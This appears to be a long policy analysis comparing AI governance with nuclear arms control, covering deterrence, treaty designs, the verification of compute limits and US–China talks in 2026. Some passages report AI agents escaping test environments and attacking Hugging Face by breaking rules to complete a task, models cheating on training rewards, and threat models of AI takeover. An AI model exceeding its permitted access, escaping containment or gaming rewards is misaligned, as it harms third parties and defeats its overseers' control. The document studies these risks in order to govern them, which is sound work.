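Biology offers another place to intervene, because a pathogen's design, like a bomb's, is harmless until someone makes it. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the design came from a frontier model or one running on a laptop, so it does not weaken merely because models get cheaper to train. But DNA is much easier to get than plutonium. Many companies sell it, some laboratories have machines that make it, and a customer could split an order between suppliers. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Even after an update, the software missed about 3 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

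## Other differences: purpose, ownership, deterrence and agreement about the danger

Copying and falling costs make AI technically hard to control. Critics of the nuclear comparison also point to political obstacles: almost everyone wants to use AI, private companies build it, rivals can't easily deter each other from developing it, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. Another difference might make control easier, because an AI system, unlike a bomb, might act against its makers' wishes, which would give rival states a common danger.

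### A technology with uses everywhere

AI Frontiers argues that nuclear controls suit a technology whose most important political use is as a weapon. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, while AI has uses in most businesses, and even armed forces want it largely for work such as logistics and intelligence analysis. Afina and Lewis, researchers at Chatham House, reject the IAEA as a model partly for the same reason. Denying other countries AI therefore deprives them of much more than denying them centrifuges.

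AI Frontiers accepts that AI might help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, but argues that more physics doctorates also bring a country closer to such weapons, and that nobody regulates degrees the way they regulate weapons. Governments have sometimes come close to doing so. In 2006 the UN Security Council called on all countries to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects that would help Iran's nuclear programme. Britain vets many foreign students who want to study sensitive technical subjects. These rules cover only a few subjects. They show that a government can restrict a small part of something with very general uses.

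Nuclear technology is also dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and military applications. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial* notes that people who compare AI today with nuclear technology in the 1940s often make this point. Governments negotiated the limits of peaceful use, which physics did not settle, and have since moved them. American and Soviet engineers once hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives, and the NPT promised its members the benefits of "peaceful" explosions. The Soviet Union carried out more than 100 of them, and India called its 1974 test peaceful too. In 1996 the UN General Assembly finally adopted a treaty against all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose, but it has never come into force.

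Governments could similarly restrict particular AI activities, such as training a very large model without containment, and leave ordinary uses alone. But they would find it harder to separate good uses from bad ones. Power-station fuel can't explode unless somebody enriches it further, so inspectors can permit the fuel and watch for the enrichment. People can use the same model weights to repair a security flaw or exploit it, with no step in between for an inspector to watch. Only a company that keeps the model on its own servers can refuse requests and vet users.

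The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is therefore a strong argument against keeping whole countries from having advanced AI, but a much weaker one against licensing the few companies that train the largest models. AI Frontiers itself calls for AI governance that resembles bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Food and Drug Administration. The FDA keeps medicines off the market until it approves them, so someone can reject nuclear nonproliferation as a model and still favour strict licensing.

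### Private companies and release decisions

Today's frontier AI models belong to the companies that train them, whereas the American government owned the bomb project even where companies did the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, but the plutonium belonged to the government, and Congress did not allow private ownership of reactor fuel until 1964.

Rebecca Gibbons, who studies nuclear politics, compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that a chief executive can likewise decide alone to release a model that harms millions, though the harm comes later, through people who misuse it. Gibbons finds the difference in restraints most troubling. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order,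 whereas a chief executive has no democratic mandate and answers to investors. She concludes that relying on corporate goodwill is not sound policy, and wants oversight that covers every developer.

OpenAI's history supports her view. Its board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and used it in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after almost all the staff threatened to leave. The comparison with a missile launch is less exact. A president may have minutes to decide and can't call a missile back, while a company has weeks to test a model and can switch it off later if it has kept the weights to itself.

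Gibbons also borrows the Pentagon's term "surety", which means that a weapon is safe, secure and under authorised control. Governments guard warheads with soldiers and build in locks against unauthorised use, whereas AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their product. Gibbons argues that if a model were as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, it would need the same surety, but she doubts that this is possible for a product that keeps spreading and improving. She wants stricter test environments, later public releases, and firm limits on AI that improves itself.

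Private ownership makes some kinds of control easier. Governments built the first nuclear bombs, and no higher authority could order them to stop. Companies must obey the law of the country they work in, and a court can fine them or freeze their assets. There are also few of them, so a regulator could know each one well. International inspection is possible too. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has inspected private chemical plants since 1997, because the governments that joined its treaty passed laws requiring companies to admit inspectors.

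Other effects make control harder. Any licensing agency faces problems of capture and expertise. Governments also depend on these companies for military technology and may want fewer restraints than the companies have chosen. Gibbons describes how the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company kept its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Courts found the designation unlawful. A state-run laboratory could hardly have refused its government's request in this way, so public ownership of AI would remove one possible source of restraint.

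LaRoche and Panda (2026), two nuclear policy specialists, argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Private ownership of AI is a reason to put domestic law first, because a government that can't compel its own companies to accept inspectors can't credibly promise another country that they will.

Some Americans want the state to take a larger part. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. This would put elected officials in charge of release decisions, but would give a rival government more reason to see the work as a threat.

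### Mutual assured destruction and its AI counterpart

Under mutual assured destruction, or MAD, two countries each have nuclear weapons that can survive the other's first strike, so each can expect devastating retaliation if it attacks. This has limited conflict between the great powers since the late 1950s, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Survival is important because if a surprise attack could destroy all of a country's missiles, its rival might be tempted to strike first, and the country itself might launch early for fear of losing them. Missiles on hidden submarines remove much of this pressure because their owner can wait.

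In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a counterpart for AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argued that rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to dominate the world through AI. The argument runs:

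1. A country that built superintelligence first could disarm or dominate the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals would therefore treat the attempt as a threat to their survival.
3. They would detect the attempt before it succeeded.
4. They could cripple it, first by espionage and hidden sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and in the end by bombing data centres.
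5. Because each country expects this, none makes the attempt.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the great powers were already in this position, since large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. To make it more stable, they wanted governments to tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage and what steps would follow. They also advised building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They opposed an AI Manhattan Project because rivals could easily find it and would have strong reasons to attack it.

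AI Frontiers gives a reason to doubt the first premise. Even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas the military value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A country with slightly better AI has an advantage, but not one that its rivals would go to war to prevent. AI Frontiers says superintelligence might be different, but calls it an ambiguous and unproven concept.

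#### Detection

Satellites could miss the decisive improvement, because it might be a new training method that fits in a short document. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals could easily miss such progress or imagine progress that had not happened. Spies inside the companies would help. Rival governments may already know a good deal if most developers could not keep out a determined intelligence agency, as the FAR.AI speaker's estimate implies. But this puts MAIM in conflict with the aim of making developers more secure, because developers that reached RAND's highest security level would also hide from rival states the information that MAIM requires.

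#### Thresholds

Both sides can recognise a nuclear test or a missile launch. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest treating AI that improves itself without human researchers as the main warning sign, but companies hand research over to AI a little at a time. A government that waits for unmistakable proof may act too late, but if it acts on the first signs, it may attack a project that was never going to succeed, and its rival would see the attack as unprovoked.

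#### Escalation

Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage at *p*. The rival's success would cost it *L*, an attack would work with probability *s*, and the attack would cost *C*, mostly through retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile, on this simple reckoning, if:

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

If *L* is 100, *C* is 20 and *s* is 0.5, the government should attack only if *p* is above 40 per cent. If the data centres are easier to destroy, so that *s* is 0.9, the threshold falls to 22 per cent. Moving the data centres away from cities may also lower *C*. So the measures that make the threat more believable also reduce the evidence a government needs before it attacks. If an attack would only delay the rival, the benefit is smaller than *L* and the government needs more evidence.

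Experience suggests that sabotage usually only causes delay. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them. An AI developer could restore much of its work from backup copies, but not damaged chips.

Great powers have also been reluctant to attack each other's weapons programmes. The United States did not bomb the Soviet Union while only America had nuclear weapons. Officials under Kennedy and Johnson considered destroying China's nuclear plants before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. Governments have bombed the programmes of much weaker countries, such as Iraq and Syria. An open attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a war between nuclear powers, so each side might doubt that the other would go beyond hidden sabotage.

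MAIM therefore requires a country to attack before it has suffered any harm, whereas under MAD it retaliates only if attacked. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, considers the AI rivalry less stable than the Cold War for another reason. Rivals who face the same dilemma many times can settle into cooperation, but AI changes so quickly that nothing about the contest stays the same for long.

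MAIM is more useful as a warning than as a policy. A government that thinks a rival may sabotage its largest AI projects has a reason to show that those projects are harmless. To do so, it would have to disclose much of the information that treaty inspectors need, including where its data centres are and what runs on them. Governments willing to exchange that information might do better to agree on limits than to plan attacks on each other.

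### Loss of control as a danger in common

During the Cold War each superpower mainly feared what the other would do with its weapons. Both also feared accidents, so they set up a direct communications link in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to warn each other of incidents that might look like an attack. But a bomb in storage had no aims of its own, and a country that secretly built more bombs endangered its rival much more than itself.

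An AI system that escapes its makers' control could endanger the country that built it as much as any other. That country would have its own reason to hold back, even if no inspector could catch it. To see how this changes the outcome of the two-firm game, suppose the players are two countries that can either race or hold back. Each country that races adds the same chance of a disaster, which would lower each country's payoff by 100.

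| Risk added by each country that races | What each country prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | To race, whatever the other does | Both race |
| Between 1% and 3% | To race only if the other holds back | One races and the other holds back |
| Above 3% | To hold back, whatever the other does | Both hold back |

The shared danger works like the expected penalty in the earlier game, except that nobody has to impose it. In the middle row the countries are playing Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each wants the other to give way, and if neither does, both get their worst result. Kluth thinks Chicken fits AI better than the prisoner's dilemma, and borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that the main danger in such a contest is losing control of events.

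These thresholds depend on made-up payoffs, but the countries act on the risk they believe in, whatever the true risk is. If one government puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at half a per cent, the first holds back and the second races. A government may also think its own scientists are more careful than its rival's, and conclude that the safest outcome is for its own side to win. Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped its pledge to pause alone.

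The incidents of 2026 are evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, but they are weak evidence for the larger fear. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke rules to complete a task people had given them, and nothing showed that they sought power for its own sake. Sceptics can treat such cases as ordinary security failures with ordinary remedies. People who fear loss of control reply that a more capable system pursuing its task in the same way could do far more damage, and that nobody knows how to prevent this reliably.

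Even governments that agree about the danger may hesitate to share what they know about preventing it. Methods that make a model follow instructions also make it a better product and a better military tool, so a country that publishes them helps its rival. A government that is behind may also suspect that a warning about losing control of AI is an attempt to preserve the leader's advantage. The Soviet Union made the same charge against the Baruch Plan.

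China and the United States agreed on one narrow point in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up anything it was known to want. An agreement to slow AI research would be a much harder test of whether they see losing control of AI as a common danger.

### No Hiroshima for AI

In 2026 the American journal *Foreign Affairs* published an essay on problems with the nuclear–AI analogy. It argues that AI has had no moment like the atomic bombings of 1945, when fear turned into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reported models that got out of test environments. But according to Minval Politika's Russian translation of the essay, these incidents were unlikely to sustain the political pressure that lasting oversight needs, because they were remote from most people's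 lives and had not done large-scale damage. The essay adds that waiting for a moment like 1945 would be too dangerous.

The essay also argues that nuclear weapons control has been less successful than people who want to copy it assume. Treaties were only one of several reasons countries gave up the bomb, and avoiding nuclear war also took luck, which copying the system would not guarantee. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo, and when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons.

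This second argument weakens the case for an "IAEA for AI" more than the first does, because Hiroshima did not produce an effective agreement either. Everyone could see what the bomb did, yet the Baruch Plan failed the following year. Pressure for limits grew after 1954, when fallout from an American test injured Japanese fishermen and people in the Marshall Islands. The first important test ban came in 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Governments have also banned some weapons without waiting for a disaster. They agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, but without inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on a huge scale.

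In 1945 no serious person doubted that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, but AI researchers don't agree even roughly on how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in late 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. More than a third put it at 10 per cent or higher, while many thought it close to zero. These figures are guesses, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

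A single shock may never settle how dangerous AI is. *Today’s AI Threat*, from the Stanford security research centre CISAC, suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Scientists argued for years about how severe it would be, because the effects would spread through several connected systems. CISAC expects AI to do similarly indirect harm, for example through disinformation that spreads distrust and fake media that weaken democratic debate. If so, the public may disagree about the cause long after the damage has started, as it has over climate change. Gradual measures such as monitoring and incident reports would then be more suitable than an emergency treaty.

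By late 2026 the heads of several large developers and members of both American parties were calling for restraint, but they did not agree on how much to give up. Kluth notes that President Trump has said whoever wins AI wins, and that China is slightly behind but its leaders don't think they can slow down without losing. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that the White House accord turned self-regulation from a bet by the companies into state policy.

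People who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI can still agree that AI agents that a company is testing should not break into other people's computers. That agreement is enough to justify rules on containment, security and incident reporting. A long halt to frontier training would mean giving up far more, and a government would probably need to believe in a much larger danger before accepting one.

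## Treaty proposals for AI and whether they could be verified

A treaty on AI has to settle what it limits, which countries join, how they check one another, what they gain by joining, and what happens to a member that cheats. Popular proposals often settle only one of these. The proposal for an "IAEA for AI", for example, includes an inspector but does not specify what the inspector should enforce. The IAEA checks promises that countries made in the NPT, and an AI agency would need similar promises.

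Good verification also helps a treaty last. Baker points out that when verification is weak, governments are less afraid of getting caught and have more reason to cheat early in case their rivals do. The other members are also less likely to discover the cheating in time to stop it.

### Four designs

| | Inspecting agency | Certification of countries | Chips for Peace | Halt on superintelligence |
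|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Large training runs, above a threshold still to be agreed | Civilian AI that falls below minimum safety standards | Dangerous frontier development | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence |
| Members | As many countries as possible | Countries that want certification | A club led by countries with advanced AI | The United States and China first, then everyone |
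| Checks | International inspectors | An organisation that audits national regulators | Mainly national regulators | A joint technical body, inspectors from both countries, and their spies |
| Gain | Reassurance about rivals | Trade with other members | Chips and a share of AI's benefits | Protection from a rival's superintelligence, and continued use of existing AI |
| Breach | A report to the members or the UN | Loss of certification and trade | Loss of chips | Sanctions, and in the end disruption of the project |

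The IAEA does least in the five countries that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. Full safeguards apply only to countries without such weapons, and the five choose which civilian plants to open to inspectors. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would have to begin with the two leading countries in AI, because they most need inspecting. NPT members also accepted inspections partly in return for help with nuclear power, and it is unclear what an AI agency would offer countries that can already buy access to good models.

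Robert Trager and colleagues proposed the certification design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries rather than companies, and a country would pass if its own regulator enforced agreed standards. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI in uncertified countries or to sell those countries AI chips.

Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the American aviation regulator judges whether other countries enforce them. In January 2014 the regulator downgraded India's rating, which stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India strengthened its own regulator and regained its rating 14 months later. The threat works because a country can easily refuse flights, but so many businesses now use AI that a ban on goods made with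 it could cover most of a country's exports. Few governments would impose such a ban on China or the United States.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" relies more on rewards. He named it after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. According to Hatz, members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and keeping essential inputs such as chips from countries that stay outside. Sharing nuclear technology helped some countries towards a bomb, but members of an AI club could let others use models on the members' servers without handing over the weights. Hatz also cites Emery-Xu and colleagues' warning that clubs of advanced countries can deepen the divide between those that have a technology and those that don't. Countries without nuclear weapons have long made the same complaint about the NPT.

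The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a worldwide halt that might last decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) proposed a similar moratorium, using provisions from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

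The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one five-hundredth the size of the example frontier run in earlier sections. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show its code and data to inspectors, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored building. Owners could keep their chips there and use them to run existing models.

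Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that people would lose useful AI, and that no government yet wants such a treaty. They think the halt is justified because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, far above the risk that regulators accept from a nuclear plant. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower, or that companies can fix the problem as they go, has little reason to accept such large sacrifices.

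### Hiding a cluster

Suppose a country signs a treaty and secretly builds a cluster that can train a frontier model within a year. At the chip speed used earlier, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations takes 14.5 million chip-days, so the country needs about 40,000 H100s. They would cost $1.2 billion and use 56 megawatts.

A country hiding a large computing cluster would leave it out of its declaration. The false declaration wouldn't help inspectors find the cluster, but if they did find it, they wouldn't have to prove what it was for, because failing to declare it would already be a violation. The Acheson–Lilienthal committee wanted a similar rule for nuclear plants in 1946.

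#### Chip records

Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors and comparing them with the declarations. They argue that even secret government projects usually buy their chips through a traceable seller at some point. Suppose the country has 2.7 million H100-equivalents, the rough estimate for China, and the hidden chips, 1.5 per cent of the total, are recorded as belonging to declared sites. Inspectors who ask to see 201 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. One missing chip wouldn't prove much, since chips break and owners throw them away, so inspectors would need a larger sample and proof that scrapped chips had been destroyed.

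Records don't help inspectors find chips that were never recorded. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The lower figure is more than twice what the hidden cluster needs. A country that makes its own chips could also divert some before anyone records them. Any treaty would therefore need a search for existing chips as well as a registry for new ones.

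#### Power and heat

Fifty-six megawatts is about one part in 20,000 of China's electricity use, far too little to show up in national statistics, but it is a lot for a single site. Scher and colleagues say that a data centre with more than 10,000 H100s can usually be spotted in satellite images by its size, substations and heat, and this one would have four times as many.

The country could put the chips inside a plant that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter. A big smelter can draw several hundred megawatts, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to make sure nobody has converted one. The country could also spread the chips over 40 ordinary buildings, which would make power data nearly useless.

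Nuclear test bans are much easier to verify than limits on AI training would be. Baker describes a network of 300 sensor stations that pick up the sound waves and airborne particles from an explosion, so inspectors can detect a test without knowing in advance where to look. A training run gives off only heat, like any other use of electricity.

#### Inspections

Inspectors can recognise a data centre as soon as they enter it, but they first need to know which building to visit and get permission. Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so treaty members can demand a challenge inspection of a site they suspect is undeclared.

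Whether the system works could depend on the rule for approving challenge inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, a council of the United States and China approves challenge inspections, and the article creating the council requires consensus for any new action. Read literally, this would let either country block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also encourages both countries to gather intelligence independently, but a spy who finds a site can't show it publicly as an inspector could. The chemical weapons rule is itself untested, because no country has ever requested a challenge inspection.

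#### Whistleblowers

Builders, electricians, chip suppliers and researchers would all have to keep the site secret. If 500 people know about it, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in any year, the chance that at least one does so over two years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the government tells only 100 people the truth, the chance falls to about 18 per cent.

Whistleblowers face severe risks in the countries where outsiders most need them. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's secret nuclear plant in 1986, was kidnapped by Israeli agents and spent 18 years in prison. Scher and colleagues expect more people to come forward under an AI treaty, because governments would sign one only when many people were afraid of AI.

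#### What gets through

If chip records, power data and whistleblowers each had an independent 40 per cent chance of exposing a secret computing cluster, it would have a 22 per cent chance (0.6³) of staying hidden. But a determined government can weaken all three at once by using smuggled chips, small buildings and a small, carefully vetted staff. This would take money and time, and the government would still have to finish before anyone noticed.

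The designs differ greatly in how much they would let a country hide.

| Design | Hidden capacity it tolerates |
|---|---|
| Inspecting agency with a limit of 10²⁶ operations | About 7,900 H100s, which need a full year to reach the limit |
| Certification | Any military cluster, since the standards cover civilian AI, plus whatever the national regulator misses |
| Chips for Peace | Whatever a member's own regulator misses; outside the club, old stocks and smuggled chips |
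| MIRI draft | 16 H100s in one place |

The MIRI figure is so low because training needs less compute as algorithms improve. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and about 2,500 years to complete the frontier run. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume from past trends, the largest safe cluster would shrink from 16 chips to less than one after three years, and inspectors would have to monitor home computers. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

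Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research on better training methods, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They argue that the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and watch for new methods in approved training runs. Research would be much harder to check than chips, because a researcher can work out an idea on paper and a government that wanted to cheat would be unlikely to report its own scientists. The ban would also give governments a reason to monitor scientists who have done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence could leave even more power with a handful of people.

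Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a less intrusive way to cope with better algorithms. A panel would lower the compute limit whenever a model reached a given level of ability with less compute than before. This would keep the limit up to date, but inspectors would still have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

A country might also withdraw from the treaty openly. The NPT lets members leave with three months' notice, and about 160,000 H100s could complete the frontier run in that time. An AI treaty that leaves the chips in place therefore gives other members very little warning. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI. Their draft therefore depends on other members acting within weeks, which governments have rarely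 done in response to nuclear breaches.

### Published models and countries outside

A treaty can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded, so the MIRI draft lets people keep running existing models. It treats any further training of them as a new run and limits it to 10²³ operations. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in about six months, without inspectors.

Some published models already exceed the draft's main limit on new training. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times that limit. They say that governments must act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, because controls would then have to cover ordinary use too. That point may have passed for some cyberattacks, given what open-weight models could do by the autumn of 2026, but it is still ahead for superintelligence,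 the draft's main concern. A treaty signed late could still prevent the most dangerous models, but it would do little about less dangerous ones.

The proposals rely mostly on withholding chips from countries that do not join. A treaty would need Taiwan because of the chipmaker TSMC, but few governments recognise Taiwan as a state. It could take part through arrangements like those used for nuclear control. Taiwan is no longer formally a party to the NPT but says it considers itself bound by it, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

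Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps two years. The two countries could therefore gain useful time without a universal treaty, but a permanent halt would have to bring in or restrain everyone else. Most people still consider the NPT a success, although four countries have built nuclear weapons outside it or after leaving it. A permanent halt on AI would have to prevent even one such failure if superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe.

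If a country kept going, they would impose sanctions and then, if necessary, disrupt its project. Against a weak state, this might mean sabotage or bombing, which have had mixed results in Iraq and Iran. Against a country with nuclear weapons, disruption raises the same risk of war as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the plan to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage.

### Helping a rival to be safe

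Rivals can also make each other safer without limits or inspections. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its warheads with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from exploding without the right code. American officials let the Soviet Union know about the idea, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too.

Jeffrey Ding studied similar cases in which the United States helped, or failed to help, the Soviet Union, Russia and China with nuclear safety. According to Hatz, he found that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides mattered most. People can share a simple idea in conversation, but complicated systems require scientists from both countries to work together closely, which can expose each side's secrets.

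The cooperation between nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s depended heavily on trust. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian laboratories worked together for years to guard and count Russia's nuclear material. American and Chinese laboratories began similar exchanges in the mid-1990s, but these ended after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing American weapons designs.

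Countries can share simple information about AI with little downside, such as a list of incidents or a warning that agents can get out of a badly isolated test environment. A method for detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities is more complicated, and explaining it might reveal what a country's best models can do. Ding's findings suggest that the United States and China could start with warnings and incident reports, but would need much more trust before they cooperated on the harder problems. Accusations that Chinese companies have copied American models make that trust harder to build, as the spying charges did in 1999.

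### The politics so far

The United States and China have taken some of these easier steps. In September 2026 their negotiators discussed AI during trade talks, which Chinese state media called candid and constructive exchanges on the subject (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). A few days later, at a summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for urgent warnings about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

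Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its aims on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of the technology. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, and warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests differ.

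Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account was more general, quoting Xi as saying the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. If Bessent's version is right, the agreement goes further than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) attributes his version to a television interview. It is also almost impossible for outsiders to check a promise about how an army makes decisions.

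On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. The details of the warning channel were still to be settled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, with American chip controls still in dispute (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

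The MIRI draft includes a possible path to a treaty, which gives a rough measure of this progress. The path begins with joint declarations, research on verification and a promise not to use AI first in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. The second stage adds secure channels, yearly confidential reports on the most important systems, and advance notice of large training runs. Limits and trial inspections follow. By late 2026 the two governments had a channel on paper and a loose principle on military use, but had not agreed to report any training runs to each other.

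Support for going further comes mostly from outside the two governments. "Pacing the Frontier", which AI company employees signed in July, asks for tools that would make a slowdown possible. That is less than a treaty, but the tools include the means of verification that a treaty needs. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for a treaty with inspections. Such a treaty would need a president willing to negotiate it and a two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify it, which would require Republican support.

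In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, both limited to non-military uses. The panel is more like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change than the IAEA, since it reports on evidence and can't inspect anything. Its reports could still make a treaty easier to agree if they narrowed the disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

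The strongest recent argument for acting soon came from Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to head safety work at the American government's AI agency. In public lectures in November 2026, he said there was a high risk that AI systems would take over within three years, meaning that people could no longer stop them. He put the chance at about 50% if developers built AI as fast as they could. He stressed that no model or past record supports this number, so it is a personal judgement.

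He cites the attack on Hugging Face as part of his evidence. In his view it went much as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to seize complete control. These are large exceptions, since a takeover requires both. He also argues that training rewards models for high scores and that they increasingly cheat to get them, sometimes learning to cheat more cleverly when developers punish them. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security and institutions to stop safely later. Slowing first would allow time to train inspectors and set up chip registries, which takes years and would be of no use if finished too late.

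### The sceptics and the nuclear record

Sceptics doubt that governments will agree to limits while they disagree about the danger. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like and see a benefit in holding back together. The United States and China have not met these conditions, although a common fear of escaped AI agents might bring them closer to doing so.

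Treaties can also be slow to negotiate. START I took nine years, on and off, far longer than Christiano thinks the world has. But leaders can move quickly when they want an agreement. In July 1963, after years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the partial test ban in less than two weeks by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. A quick AI treaty would probably also have to leave out the activities that are hardest to verify, which are research and the use of small clusters.

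The charge that a treaty would entrench whoever is ahead is harder to answer, because some American leaders say openly that they want to keep their lead. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) quotes the Trump administration's goal of "global AI dominance" and a statement in which Anthropic urged the government to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Ferguson compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only America had the bomb. A Chinese official reading these statements has good reason to see an American offer of limits as another Baruch Plan. The offer would be more believable if it restricted America's own largest training runs from the first day, as the MIRI draft does.

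Ferguson nevertheless argues for arms control on AI. He points out that the superpowers began to limit nuclear weapons seriously only after the Cuban missile crisis. They agreed to a communications link and a partial test ban in 1963, and the NPT and limits on missiles followed over the next decade. Inspections also grew stronger gradually. On this view, the warning channel of 2026 is a normal first step, and the lack of a full treaty is little evidence of what is possible later.

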